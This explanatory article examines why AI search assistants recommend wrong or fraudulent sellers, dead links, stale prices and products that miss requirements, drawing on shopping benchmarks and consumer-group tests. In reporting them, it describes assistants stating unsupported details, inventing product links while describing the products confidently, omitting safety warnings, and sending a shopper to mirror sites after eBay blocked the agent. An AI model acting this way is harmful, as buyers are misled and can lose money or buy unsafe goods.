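# Why AI search assistants name wrong sellers, dead links and unavailable products

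## What a product-finding answer claims and how an AI search assistant produces it

An AI search assistant is a chatbot that can search the web. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, and writes one answer from what it finds and what the model learned in training. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot are the best-known examples. A product-finding query is a request to find a specific product, or one that meets stated requirements, and a place to buy it now. Some answers name shops that do not exist or that cheat their customers. Others link to missing pages, or give prices and availability that nobody checked.

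Many people use AI assistants to shop, at least occasionally. Adobe (2026), which sells analytics software to retailers, surveyed consumers in July and found that 42% had used AI assistants for online shopping, four percentage points more than in March. That is probably high for the general public. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) is based on a February survey, and if only half of adults use chatbots, Adobe's figure would mean that most of those users have shopped with one. Regular use is much rarer. EMARKETER's *AI emerges as a new shopping gateway* cites a November 2025 survey in which 16% of consumers regularly or always used AI to shop. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reported that 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% a year earlier, though many of their reasons had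 to do with gifts being personal. Even so, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% over the year before.

### Four claims in one answer

Here is an invented example. The kneading paddle of a bread machine has snapped, and the maker stopped producing the machine, a Norvane BM-210, nine years ago. The owner asks an assistant where to buy a new paddle. The answer recommends a "BM-210 replacement paddle" from a shop called Brackwell & Tarn Spares, gives a link, and adds that the part costs $18.50 and is in stock. (The machine, the shop and the price are all fictitious.)

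The answer reads as a single piece of advice, but a careful buyer would have to check four things in it:

1. The product exists and fits. Somebody made a paddle for this machine, and this is that paddle.
2. The seller exists and is honest. Brackwell & Tarn is a real business that ships what it sells.
3. The link opens that product's page, and not an error message, the shop's front page or some other paddle.
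4. The buyer can order the paddle now, for $18.50.

If each of the four claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, a figure assumed here for illustration, all four would be true about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). The answer would then contain at least one false claim about one time in three, even though each claim is fairly reliable on its own. For the whole answer to be right 90% of the time, each claim would have to be true about 97.4% of the time.

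This calculation assumes that the claims are independent, which is doubtful because one failure can cause others. If Brackwell & Tarn does not exist, no link can open its product page and nobody can buy anything there. With each claim still at 0.9, the chance that all four are true could be as high as 90%, if the failures always fell on the same answers, or as low as 60%, if no two failures ever coincided. Since failures tend to cluster, the chance seems likely to be above 66%. However, each of the four claims combines at least two simpler ones (the paddle exists, the paddle fits), and eight independent claims at 0.9 would all be true only 43% of the time.

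The claims also differ in how easily a buyer can check them and how much harm a mistake does. A buyer can test the link by clicking it. If the seller is honest, the product page shows the correct price and stock. To confirm that the product fits, the buyer may need a part number or an old manual, and a buyer who skips this check discovers a mistake only when the parcel arrives. The seller's honesty is the hardest claim to judge online, and a mistake about it can lose the buyer the most money.

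IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey*, a 2025 study by an American advertising trade body, provides some evidence on which of these faults shoppers meet. Its researchers had 150 US users of AI tools record their screens and talk through more than 450 shopping sessions. Common problems included broken or outdated links, prices and availability that differed from those on retailers' own pages, and recommendations of the wrong size, fit or compatibility. These are failures of three of the four claims. Dishonest sellers are not on the list, but recordings that end at the checkout are unlikely to reveal them, so their absence is weak evidence of how common they are. Most shoppers seem to know that the answers need checking, as 89% verified what the AI told them against other sources. IAB wrote the study for marketers and recruited people who already used AI, so it is more useful for identifying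 faults than for estimating how often they occur.

### From the question to the links

Everything in the bread-machine answer comes from one of two sources. The first is parametric knowledge, which is what the model retained from training. Training stores this knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what text the model produces, and it doesn't change after training ends. It also carries no reliable record of where it came from, so a model can name a shop even when there is no page to cite.

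The second is retrieval, which fetches web pages or product records for the model to read before it answers. A claim is grounded if a retrieved page supports it. A grounded claim can still be false, for example when a scam website lists the paddle as in stock for $18.50 but has none to sell.

How the two sources mix depends on a sequence of steps. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced that sequence in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They divide it into deciding to search, writing queries and composing a response. The conversations cover questions of every sort, but a product-finding query goes through the same stages. Splitting these stages into six steps helps locate errors.

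**Deciding whether to search.** The model can answer from what it learned in training or call a search tool. Amani and colleagues found that this choice depends partly on standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant and partly on the model itself, and that it varies widely between platforms. If the assistant does not search, any of the four claims may be wrong. The shop may have closed since training ended, and the web address may be a plausible guess. The model did not learn today's price and stock in training, so anything it states about them is either old or made up.

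**Writing queries.** When it does search, the model rewrites the request as one or more queries, usually much shorter than what the user typed. It may send several at once, or send one and use the results to refine the next. This is the first step where an error can make the claim about fit wrong. A query such as "Norvane bread machine paddle" omits the model number, so the assistant could recommend a paddle for the BM-250 instead, even if every later step works correctly. The model can also add a different machine's part number from its parametric knowledge.

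**Receiving results.** A search engine returns a limited list of pages, typically as titles, addresses and short extracts. For shopping, the results may instead be product records, which some platforms get from a product feed, a structured file of products, prices and stock that a merchant submits and updates. Soper and Day (2025), in *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, wrote that many shopping chatbots essentially take retailers' product listings and give the user a link to buy. Errors in the results carry over into the answer. The results may include a fraudulent shop or an extract showing last month's price, or they may omit the right page, in which case the nearest match tends to take its place.

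**Reading some of the pages.** The assistant may open a few of the results, or it may open none and work from the extracts alone. Opening the product page gives it the best chance of catching an outdated price or a sold-out part, and of seeing whether the page mentions the BM-210 at all. It can still get these details wrong because, as Soper and Day point out, retailers built their websites for humans who look and click. A price may depend on an option the shopper selects, and "in stock" may refer to a different variant.

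**Composing the answer.** The model then writes an answer from both the retrieved text and what it learned in training, and the reader can't tell which parts came from where. In the conversations and tests that Amani and colleagues examined, at least 15% of claims had no support in any page the search had returned, and these were also the least accurate. In the bread-machine case, the model might take the price from one page and the shop from another, and add an assurance about fit that appears on neither. Each piece could be traceable to something real even though no shop makes the combined offer. Any of the four claims can therefore be wrong at this point, even after a good search.

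**Attaching links.** Most links in an answer are copied from the search results, and a small share come from parametric knowledge. A copied link points to a page that the search engine had on record, but the page may have since moved or disappeared. A link from parametric knowledge may match the shop's usual address format and still lead nowhere. A working link can also be attached to the wrong sentence. Amani and colleagues found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a different cited page than the one placed next to them. A user who clicks a link and sees a real shop has therefore confirmed that the shop has a website, but may not have confirmed anything about the paddle.

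### Four kinds of error

The same claim can fail for different reasons, so knowing which claim failed is not enough to diagnose the problem. Suppose the owner of the bread machine cannot buy the paddle from Brackwell & Tarn. There are four possible explanations, and a different measure would have prevented the failure in each case.

The model may generate the name of a shop that never existed. The natural remedy is to let the assistant name only sellers and addresses it has retrieved. Fresher data would not help, because there is no record to update.

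The information may also be stale, meaning that it was once right but no longer is. Brackwell & Tarn sold the paddle until March, then ran out. Requiring a source for every claim does little to prevent this error, because the cited page did offer the paddle when the search engine last visited it. Checking again at the time of answering helps, as does using a product feed that the merchant updates often.

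A mismatched result is a real product, page or shop that does not fit the request. For example, the paddle is on sale at $18.50 and the link works, but the part is for the wrong model, the BM-250. Software that checks only links and stock will pass this answer. To catch the mismatch, the assistant has to compare each of the user's requirements with the product's specifications, and it can do that only if it kept those requirements when it wrote its search queries.

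Last, the website may be real but the shop fraudulent, meaning that it impersonates a retailer, takes money without delivering, or sells counterfeits. Such a shop can pass every test described so far, because its page opens, describes exactly the right paddle and shows it in stock at an appealing price. Evidence of fraud has to come from outside the site, such as complaints by earlier customers or the age of its web address.

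A fix for one kind of error can still allow another. Confining an assistant to retrieved pages should remove most fabricated sellers, but it doesn't exclude fraudulent shops, which have pages too. Users can also easily mistake the cause of a dead link, a web address that returns an error such as 404 (page not found), because they see the same message whether the address is fabricated or stale. If the page once existed, a search on the shop's own site may well turn up the paddle at a new address, but if the model made the address up, the shop may never have carried the part.

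### Why these queries are hard

The bread-machine paddle is hard to find for three separate reasons, none of which apply to many everyday purchases. An assistant that does well with popular headphones may therefore do badly with the paddle.

The part is rare, and few pages mention it, so the model learned little about it in training and a search has little to find. Pages about similar paddles for more common machines are plentiful. Search does not fully make up for what a model did not learn in training. Amani and colleagues found that answers scored lower when models searched than when they did not, although the prompts that led to searches may have been harder.

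Price and stock can change by the hour. The merchant's database holds the authoritative record, and any copy of it may soon be out of date. When OpenAI released a shopping research tool in November 2025, it cautioned that the tool "might make mistakes about product details", including price and availability, and advised users to visit merchants' sites, according to Soper and Day. They also report a complaint from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that shopping agents often display incorrect prices and delivery estimates. Jassy was describing competitors of Amazon's own assistant, so his complaint alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI's warning about its own product supports it on prices.

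The third difficulty is that perhaps nobody sells the paddle any more. The right response is then abstention, which means saying that the product was not found, or that the answer is not known, instead of guessing. But search results make it hard to establish that a product is unavailable. Hardly any web page announces that no shop stocks a given part, and an empty search looks the same whether the part is gone or the query was poor. Searches are also seldom empty, because a search engine usually returns something close. The wording "where can I buy" further encourages a guess, because it implies that someone sells the part. For the owner of the BM-210, the most useful reply might be that several searches found no new paddle for sale, together with the part number to look for in second-hand listings.

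## How the assistant searches and why it returns products that do not fit

The owner of the BM-210 gets a useful answer only if the assistant searches, names the right machine in its query, receives pages from shops that stock the part, and rejects paddles for other machines. This last step appears to be the weakest. In the most detailed test so far, search tools helped models find more suitable products but also brought in so many unsuitable ones that the share of good recommendations rose only slightly for most models.

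### Whether the assistant searches

Models differ greatly in how often they search. In a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Amani and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from donated ChatGPT conversations and sent them to four models through their APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to reach a model. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Half of the prompts had triggered a search in the original ChatGPT conversations, far more than the 14% for GPT-5.3-chat. However, a model may receive different instructions through the API than in the ChatGPT app, so the 14% may not reflect how often the app searches.

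Those instructions explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 of the 1,000 prompts instead of 634. It still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat did, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the models themselves.

Searching usually improved the answers. Models might search on harder prompts, so Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had searched and reran them with search switched off. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50, Grok's from 3.30 to 3.81 and DeepSeek's from 2.50 to 3.13. Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, though its answers became more complete. We should not read much into such a small drop, because another AI model assigned the scores, and in a check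 of 30 answers its accuracy score came within one point of the human raters' median only 67% of the time.

These prompts covered every kind of question, and the researchers did not score shopping answers separately. But they found that shopping, travel and weather were among the topics that most often led to a search, so a failure to search probably causes fewer bad product answers than the 14% figure implies. The study did not include Gemini, Perplexity or Copilot.

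### From a long request to a short query

Nearly 80% of the donated prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the models' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The models drew on earlier messages as well as the latest one, which helps if the owner of the bread machine gave the model number at the start of the conversation. The average number of queries per prompt ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok, and later queries tended to add dates, places and names.

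A worked example shows what can go wrong. It comes from Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ShoppingComp*, a test of shopping assistants by researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In a request of more than 200 words, a buyer asks for a gaming monitor that works with three devices, copes with strong afternoon sun, keeps colors accurate for video editing, rotates to portrait and fits a desk 60 cm deep. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned this into a single query: "4K 144Hz gaming monitor with KVM switch and pivot stand". (A KVM switch lets several computers share one screen and keyboard.)

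The query leaves out the desk, the sunlight and the colors. It also adds 4K resolution, which the buyer never asked for, and the criteria that experts wrote for this request allow a lower resolution. Gemini could still consider the omitted details when it read a product page, and it rejected that monitor because its stand was too deep for the desk. The added requirement seems harder to correct, because a search for 4K monitors tends to leave out the others, and the model may never see the products it has ruled out by mistake.

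OpenAI's GPT-5 handled the same request very differently. Its first query asked for the specifications of a particular Acer monitor, a name that must have come from its training because it had not yet searched for anything. It then looked up many other monitors by name and checked their specifications, taking 41 steps in all. This approach can work well for gaming monitors, which reviewers write about constantly. It would help little with the paddle, because GPT-5 probably could not name any parts that fit without searching.

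### Shops that the search misses

Even a good query returns only a small part of the web. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 14 pages per query, Claude's and Grok's about 9, and DeepSeek's between 5 and 6. Many of these pages came from a few large websites, with ten sites supplying 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in both but did not appear in Claude's results. The models also generally favored the more popular sites when choosing which results to cite.

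Small shops probably lose out, though Amani and colleagues did not measure this. A parts dealer with few visitors competes with forums, video sites and large retailers for perhaps a dozen places. Filters against bad shops could make this worse. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) that its shopping tool avoids "low-quality or spammy sites". That should protect buyers from some fraudulent shops, but it might also exclude an honest dealer with an old-fashioned website. OpenAI has an allowlisting process for merchants who want to make sure they can appear, but a small dealer may never hear of it.

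Other shops are missing because they have asked AI companies to stay away, using a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should not open. OpenAI uses different programs for different jobs. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot supports ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User fetches live pages to answer a user's question. A shop that blocks only GPTBot can therefore still appear in answers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, while 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. These figures cover all kinds of websites, including news outlets.

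Amazon is the most important retailer to have blocked AI assistants. By August 2025 it had restricted programs from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google, according to Modern Retail (2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reported that Amazon later also restricted ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot. Walmart, Target and Etsy instead formed partnerships with ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail. A robots.txt file is only a request, and a program can ignore it.

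The disputes in 2026 have mostly been about AI agents, which browse shops and place orders for a user. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reported that Amazon banned Muse, Meta's assistant, in September, while Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. eBay had not restricted AI bots when Amazon began to, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*. By November 2026 it was blocking some agents, including Muse, according to *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026). The pages of a shop that blocks agents may still appear in an assistant's search results, but an agent cannot open the product page to check a detail.

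Some of the blocking is accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, noted that security systems can mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, gives the example of Walmart, whose routine bot checks interfered with Muse even though Walmart is a Meta partner.

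*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often shops are unreadable. Researchers at the company Evolutionairy AI visited 555 merchants' websites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. At 18.9% of all the sites, and 29% of the retailers' sites, neither program could read the home page. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that 7% to 15% of 10,000 websites blocked automated browsers, depending on how the browser was set up. Neither result can be used directly as a failure rate for ChatGPT or Gemini, because a shop may admit a well-known assistant and refuse an unfamiliar research program, or the reverse, and because the 555 merchants were clients of just two payment companies.

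A page can also open without the product details. Many shops send the browser an almost blank page with a script, a small program that fills in the product, price and stock. Shoppers don't notice because their browsers run the script, but a simple program that downloads the page without running it receives only the blank part. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large merchants closely and found that one served an almost blank page to a plain download program but complete pages to an automated browser that ran scripts. Four merchants are too few to show how common the problem is, but the result does show that an assistant may open a page without receiving the product details.

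When an assistant cannot reach a shop, it should ideally tell the user. Apetrei describes an eBay shopper who had Muse compile a daily list of watches until the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. But when journalists at The Verge tried other requests, Muse sometimes sent them to outside websites that mirrored eBay's listings. Assistants may also use old copies of a shop's pages. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) tested 18 chatbots after some of the researchers' own websites were taken offline and others were given a robots.txt file that blocked scrapers. Twelve chatbots still returned content from both groups of sites. A block therefore does not reliably remove a shop from the answers, and it may leave the assistant with a worse source for the same product.

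### Details with no source behind them

The model fills some of the remaining gaps with claims that no retrieved page supports. These made up at least 15% to 20% of the claims that Amani and colleagues checked. In the ChatGPT conversations, they scored an average of 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. The difference was larger for Grok (3.40 against 4.40) and smaller for DeepSeek (3.92 against 4.17).

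The true share of unsupported claims could be somewhat lower, because the researchers had to download the pages again to check the claims, and some would not open. A disproportionate number of those pages may belong to shops that block automated visitors. The accuracy gap is harder to dismiss, since it appeared on all four platforms.

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark from the company Mercor, examines the same problem in shopping. Experts such as personal shoppers and magazine editors wrote 100 shopping tasks and a list of criteria for each. One published example asks for two laptops that can run a particular video game and cost no more than 800 Canadian dollars each. Most of the shopping criteria involve facts that the model should have found on the web. On these, an answer gains a point if it meets the criterion and the web sources support the claim, gets zero if it does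 not meet the criterion, and loses a point if it appears to meet it but the sources do not support the claim. An answer that fails the central requirement, which is the price in the laptop example, gets zero for the whole task.

Mercor ran ten models with search switched on in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 Pro had the best shopping score, 45.4%, but because of the penalties, this is not the percentage of its recommendations that were right. The scores for particular criteria are more informative. The models scored between 68% and 82% on returning the number of products requested, but between −28% and 23% on price and between −25% and 21% on the features of the product or seller. A negative score means that unsupported claims outnumbered supported ones. The answers tended to list the right number of products but to be weakest on the details that determine whether a product fits. Newer models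 have since replaced all ten, and ACE did not include a human comparison.

### Why the recommendations miss requirements

ShoppingComp compares models with people and gives the clearest account of how each goes wrong. Its 145 tasks consist of 97 difficult shopping requests, which experts either wrote or checked after a model had drafted them, and 48 tasks that contain a hidden safety problem. Thirty-five experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, and 15 annotators spent a further 3,000.

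For each request, the team first turned the buyer's needs into specific criteria, so "a rice cooker for a family of three or four" became a capacity of about three liters. They then gathered candidate products from web searches, experts' suggestions and software that finds similar items. Annotators checked each candidate against every criterion and recorded the evidence. Most candidates failed at least one criterion. For a request about a gaming mouse, only three of the 34 candidates met them all.

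The models could search Google and read web pages, and each attempted every task five times. Tou and colleagues compared their recommendations with the list of verified products. The two main measures were precision, the share of recommended products that were correct, and recall, the share of correct products that the model recommended. F1 combines them into one number that is high only when both are high. A separate score gives the average share of the criteria that each recommended product met. Human experts and annotators did the same tasks.

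| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Criteria met per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Human annotators | 39.4% | 20.8% | 27.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.3% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 57.1% |
| ChatGPT deep research | 17.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 59.3% |
| Gemini deep research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the right products than the experts did, but its precision was about a third of theirs. Suppose that 100 products on the market satisfy a set of requests. With these scores, GPT-5.2 would recommend about 193 products, of which 26 would be right, and the experts would recommend about 64, of which 25 would be right. The model would therefore recommend more than four times as many wrong products as the experts (about 167 against 39).

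Every model in the test had higher recall than precision, and both groups of people had the reverse. Tou and colleagues think that people start from the requirements and keep only products that satisfy them, while models gather products related to the request and filter them weakly. Consistent with this, the last column of the table shows that GPT-5.2's average recommendation met about half of the criteria, so most of its errors were probably near misses. These may be more troublesome for buyers than obvious errors because they are harder to notice. Someone looking for a kneading paddle might order one for the BM-250 and discover only when it arrives that it doesn't fit.

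Without search tools, recall ranged from 5.7% for GPT-4o to 16.0% for GPT-5.2, according to the results table in Tou and colleagues' paper. Their main text gives only 1% to 3%, but the table is probably more reliable. Search raised GPT-5.2's recall to 26.0%, but its precision rose only from 12.1% to 13.5%, even though it used its tools more than 22 times per task on average. Changing the search engine made little difference in the one case they tried, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are fairly strong evidence that, for requests like these, the main weakness is in checking products against the requirements. For the bread-machine paddle, which few pages mention, finding it at all may still be the bigger obstacle.

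There are several reasons not to read these scores as error rates for everyday shopping:

- The team removed questions that most of the tested models had answered correctly, as well as those with more than ten right answers. This makes the test harder than ordinary shopping. It also tilts the comparison with people, because the team dropped questions that were easy for models and did not do the same for questions that were easy for humans.
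- The list of right products may be incomplete. If a model recommends a suitable product that the annotators never considered, it counts as an error. This affects people too, and even the experts found only a quarter of the listed products, so the gap between people and models is more informative than either score alone.
- The tools could read pages that a real assistant may not be able to. In the monitor example, Gemini took its information from a product page on Amazon, which asks many AI companies' programs to keep out.
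- The models are out of date. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and the leading companies have replaced it and its rivals since.

The last point matters a great deal because models improve quickly, and we are unsure how a current model would score. Newer benchmarks use different tasks, so they do not settle the question. *ComboShoppingBench* (August 2026) tests whether models can fill a whole basket within a budget using coupons, and it identifies requirements that build up across several items as one of the main remaining difficulties. This suggests that models still have trouble keeping track of many requirements at once, at least in harder tasks than finding one product. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping advice using real customer conversations and 1,328 criteria written for the individual cases. It pairs the conversations with 1,603 product records, so it tests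 choosing well among known products more than finding them on the open web.

An assistant cannot check some requirements because the shop has not published the information. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined 330 online stores and could work out the full cost of an order at only 18. When an assistant says an order will total less than $20, it is often guessing the delivery charge or tax.

### OpenAI's own figures

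OpenAI has tested its shopping research tool in a similar way. The tool asks the user clarifying questions, searches for several minutes and produces a buyer's guide. It runs on a small version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for shopping. The company wrote difficult requests with many constraints and measured "product accuracy", the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements, such as price, color, material and specifications.

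OpenAI showed the results in a chart, and press accounts of it disagree. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* gives 64% for shopping research and 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, a general model. Search Engine Journal gives 52% for shopping research and 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search. OpenAI's written announcement doesn't resolve the conflict because it includes the definition but none of the percentages. On either account, shopping research did much better than ordinary search, but 36% or 48% of the products it recommended, depending on the account, failed to meet the request.

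Product accuracy is a form of precision, but it is not directly comparable with the 13.5% from ShoppingComp, because the questions and the marking were different. It also does not measure recall, so a tool that recommended one safe choice and missed nine better ones would score 100%. OpenAI designed the test and chose which systems to include, so the improvement over its own ordinary search is more persuasive than the score itself.

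### Products that match the request but are poor or unsafe

A product can have every feature the buyer listed and still be a bad purchase. ShoppingComp tests for one version of this problem with 48 safety tasks. In one task, the buyer wants a compact microwave and mentions using stainless-steel baking pans, which are dangerous in a microwave, so a good answer has to include a warning. ChatGPT's deep research tool recommended a Panasonic oven and praised its stable baking tray, but gave no warning about metal. Human experts passed 77% of the safety tasks, GPT-5 passed 37% and GPT-5.2 passed 35%.

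Two consumer organizations have compared chatbots' recommendations with the results of their own laboratory tests. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* describes a test by Which?, the British consumer group. Its staff gave the free version of ChatGPT three types of prompt for each of 20 product categories: a plain request for five products, a request with a price limit, and a request for a particular feature. The group's experts judged that fewer than half of the searches they analyzed produced a good set of recommendations.

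Morgan highlighted eight of the products as unsafe, insecure or poor. One was a child car seat that had passed the tests regulations require but was the subject of a Which? safety alert after a crash test. Another was a Google Pixel 4a, a phone whose guaranteed security updates had ended in August 2023. When the testers explicitly asked for fitness trackers with accurate step tracking, ChatGPT included a Xiaomi band and told them it met that requirement, although the band had earned one star out of five for measuring distance from steps.

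The Australian group CHOICE ran a similar exercise in October 2024 with the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports that ChatGPT "highly recommended" a robot vacuum that had scored 25% for picking up pet hair, the equal second-worst result in CHOICE's latest review. Meta AI suggested a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests because soft areas of the mattress could suffocate a baby. Stokke, which makes the bassinet, had an outside laboratory retest the mattress, and it passed. Kmart, which sells the cot, produced reports from other laboratories showing that its products met safety standards. CHOICE stands by its results. The chatbots also sometimes named models that few Australian shops sell, or gave a brand without a model.

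Neither group set out to measure an error rate. Both reported their worst examples, and both sell reviews that compete with free chatbot advice. The CHOICE answers are two years old, Which? does not date its test, and current assistants search far more often. Still, the two tests establish a kind of error that a buyer cannot detect by reading the product page. A manufacturer's page for the robot vacuum will describe its suction power but is unlikely to mention that it scored 25% on pet hair. Which? keeps its full test results for paying members, so an assistant that reads only public pages may not find the evidence against a product even if it looks.

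## Links that lead nowhere or to the wrong page

In the study closest to ordinary shopping, between a quarter and just over half of the product links from well-known assistants led to an error or to the wrong kind of page. Studies of other kinds of questions found far fewer bad links, probably in part because shop pages are unusually hard to link to. Software can prevent many of the dead links by testing each one before the user sees the answer.

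### Writing an address from memory

A language model writes a web address the same way it writes a sentence, by producing short pieces of text called tokens one at a time, each chosen based on everything before it. This process doesn't check whether the finished address exists. The first part of the address is usually easy to get right for a large shop, because the shop's name appears many times in the training data. How difficult the rest is depends on how the shop builds its addresses.

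Many shops build the addresses of their product pages from words. Brackwell & Tarn might sell a kneading paddle for the BM-210 bread maker at an address ending in "bm-210-kneading-paddle", and a model trained on thousands of similar addresses could produce that ending without ever having read the page. If the shop had chosen "paddle-bread-maker-bm210", the guessed link would fail, because a web server normally needs an exact match.

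The manager of a French shop, scalblog, reported in *Chat gpt mentions the shopify store but translates the url* that ChatGPT had mentioned the shop but translated the address of one of its products. The translated address returned a 404 error, although the shop listed the product at a different address. A Shopify employee looked into it and thought the problem probably arose on ChatGPT's side, but nobody established how ChatGPT produced the address. This is a single case, but it shows that a dead link can hide a real product from a real shop. A buyer who followed the link might well have concluded that neither existed.

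Amazon's addresses are the hardest for a model to produce from memory. Each product has a ten-character code, which usually starts with "B0" and continues with eight letters and digits. Nothing about the product helps to predict those eight characters, and one wrong character breaks the link. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each of them right, it will produce the whole code correctly about 85% of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.851). At 95% per character, that falls to 66%. To get 99% of codes right, the model would need to get each character right about 99.87% of the time.

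The calculation is a simplification, because a token often covers several characters and because a model has probably memorized a few popular codes well and most others not at all. The paddle's code is likely one it hasn't memorized. A wrong code will usually lead to an error rather than another product, since eight letters and digits allow up to 2.8 trillion combinations (36⁸), far more than Amazon needs.

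### Copying an address from the search results

Models copy text much more reliably than they recall it. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost flawlessly reproduced strings of 30 to 3,000 random letters, which no model could have memorized.

The usual explanation is that a model finds where the sequence it has just written appeared earlier in the text, then writes whatever came next there. If it has written "B07K" and the search results contain "B07KQ", it writes "Q" next. This depends on each sequence being distinctive. When Guo and colleagues used long runs of the same letter, the models often stopped too early or too late. Product codes rarely contain such runs, but a page of search results can contain dozens of codes that begin alike. Their experiment did not test whether a model might start copying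 one code and finish with another.

An assistant that has found the right page should therefore rarely miscopy its address, but the search tool can supply a bad one. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined the records behind broken product links to see whether models had miscopied the addresses. It found that some addresses from Gemini's own search tool were already invalid, so a model could copy them exactly and still give the user a dead link.

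### How often product links fail

AgenticShop is the most useful study of product links because it tested well-known assistants on the open web and opened the pages they recommended. The researchers, most of them at Yonsei University in Seoul, presented it at the Web Conference in April 2026. They built 350 shopping tasks from the purchase histories and reviews of real Amazon customers. For each customer, GPT-5-mini wrote a description of their tastes and a checklist of about 20 requirements covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance, and delivery or seller.

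In 150 of the tasks, the buyer wants a particular grocery product and gives its exact name, its main features, or its brand and type. In another 150, the buyer wants a type of product for the home, an electronic device or something to wear. The last 50 contain no request, so the system must suggest products based on a description of the buyer.

Kim and colleagues gave the tasks to four search assistants and to four agents that operate a web browser. They loaded each recommended page in an automated browser. A link failed if it was invalid, typically returning a 404 error, or if it opened something other than a product page, such as a list of search results. They report each system's overall failure rate and the share of failures of each type. Multiplying the overall rate by each share gives the last two columns below.

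| System | Links that failed | Dead links, as a share of all recommendations | Wrong kind of page, as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 24.8% | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1% | unclear | unclear |
| Perplexity Pro | 56.1% | 49.1% | 7.0% |
| SeeAct (agent) | 32.7% | 26.8% | 5.8% |
| Browser Use (agent) | 39.1% | 34.0% | 5.1% |
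| WebVoyager (agent) | 41.5% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| Agent-E (agent) | 59.1% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

About 18% of ChatGPT Search's recommendations had a dead link, and about 49% of Perplexity's did. The paper's figures for Gemini contain a mistake. It lists 92.36% of Gemini's failed links as dead and 87.64% as opening the wrong kind of page, which adds up to 180%. If the second number should be 7.64%, about 47% of Gemini's recommendations had a dead link. If the first should be 12.36%, about 6% did. The higher figure seems more likely, because most failed links from each of the other seven systems were dead.

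Surprisingly, the agents did no better than ChatGPT Search, even though they had browsed the shops themselves. They still wrote invalid links at the end of a task. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had too much text to handle at that point, since it was deciding what to do next and judging the products at the same time. Agents also often stopped at a page listing several products, although they were instructed to return links to individual ones.

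These numbers probably overstate the problem for a buyer today. The study tested assistants from 2025 that newer models have since replaced. Some shops also block automated browsers, so a page that looked dead to the researchers might have opened for a person. The study did not separate fabricated links from stale ones, but when the researchers inspected the answers by hand, they found invented Amazon codes and addresses with a section missing, so fabrication explains at least some of the failures.

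Buyers could not tell from the surrounding text that a link was bad. Assistants often wrote detailed descriptions of products whose links they had invented, based on what the buyer had said they needed. An answer might describe the BM-210 paddle as durable, easy to clean and right for an older machine simply because the owner had asked for those things. A description that closely matches the request is therefore poor evidence that the assistant has found a product.

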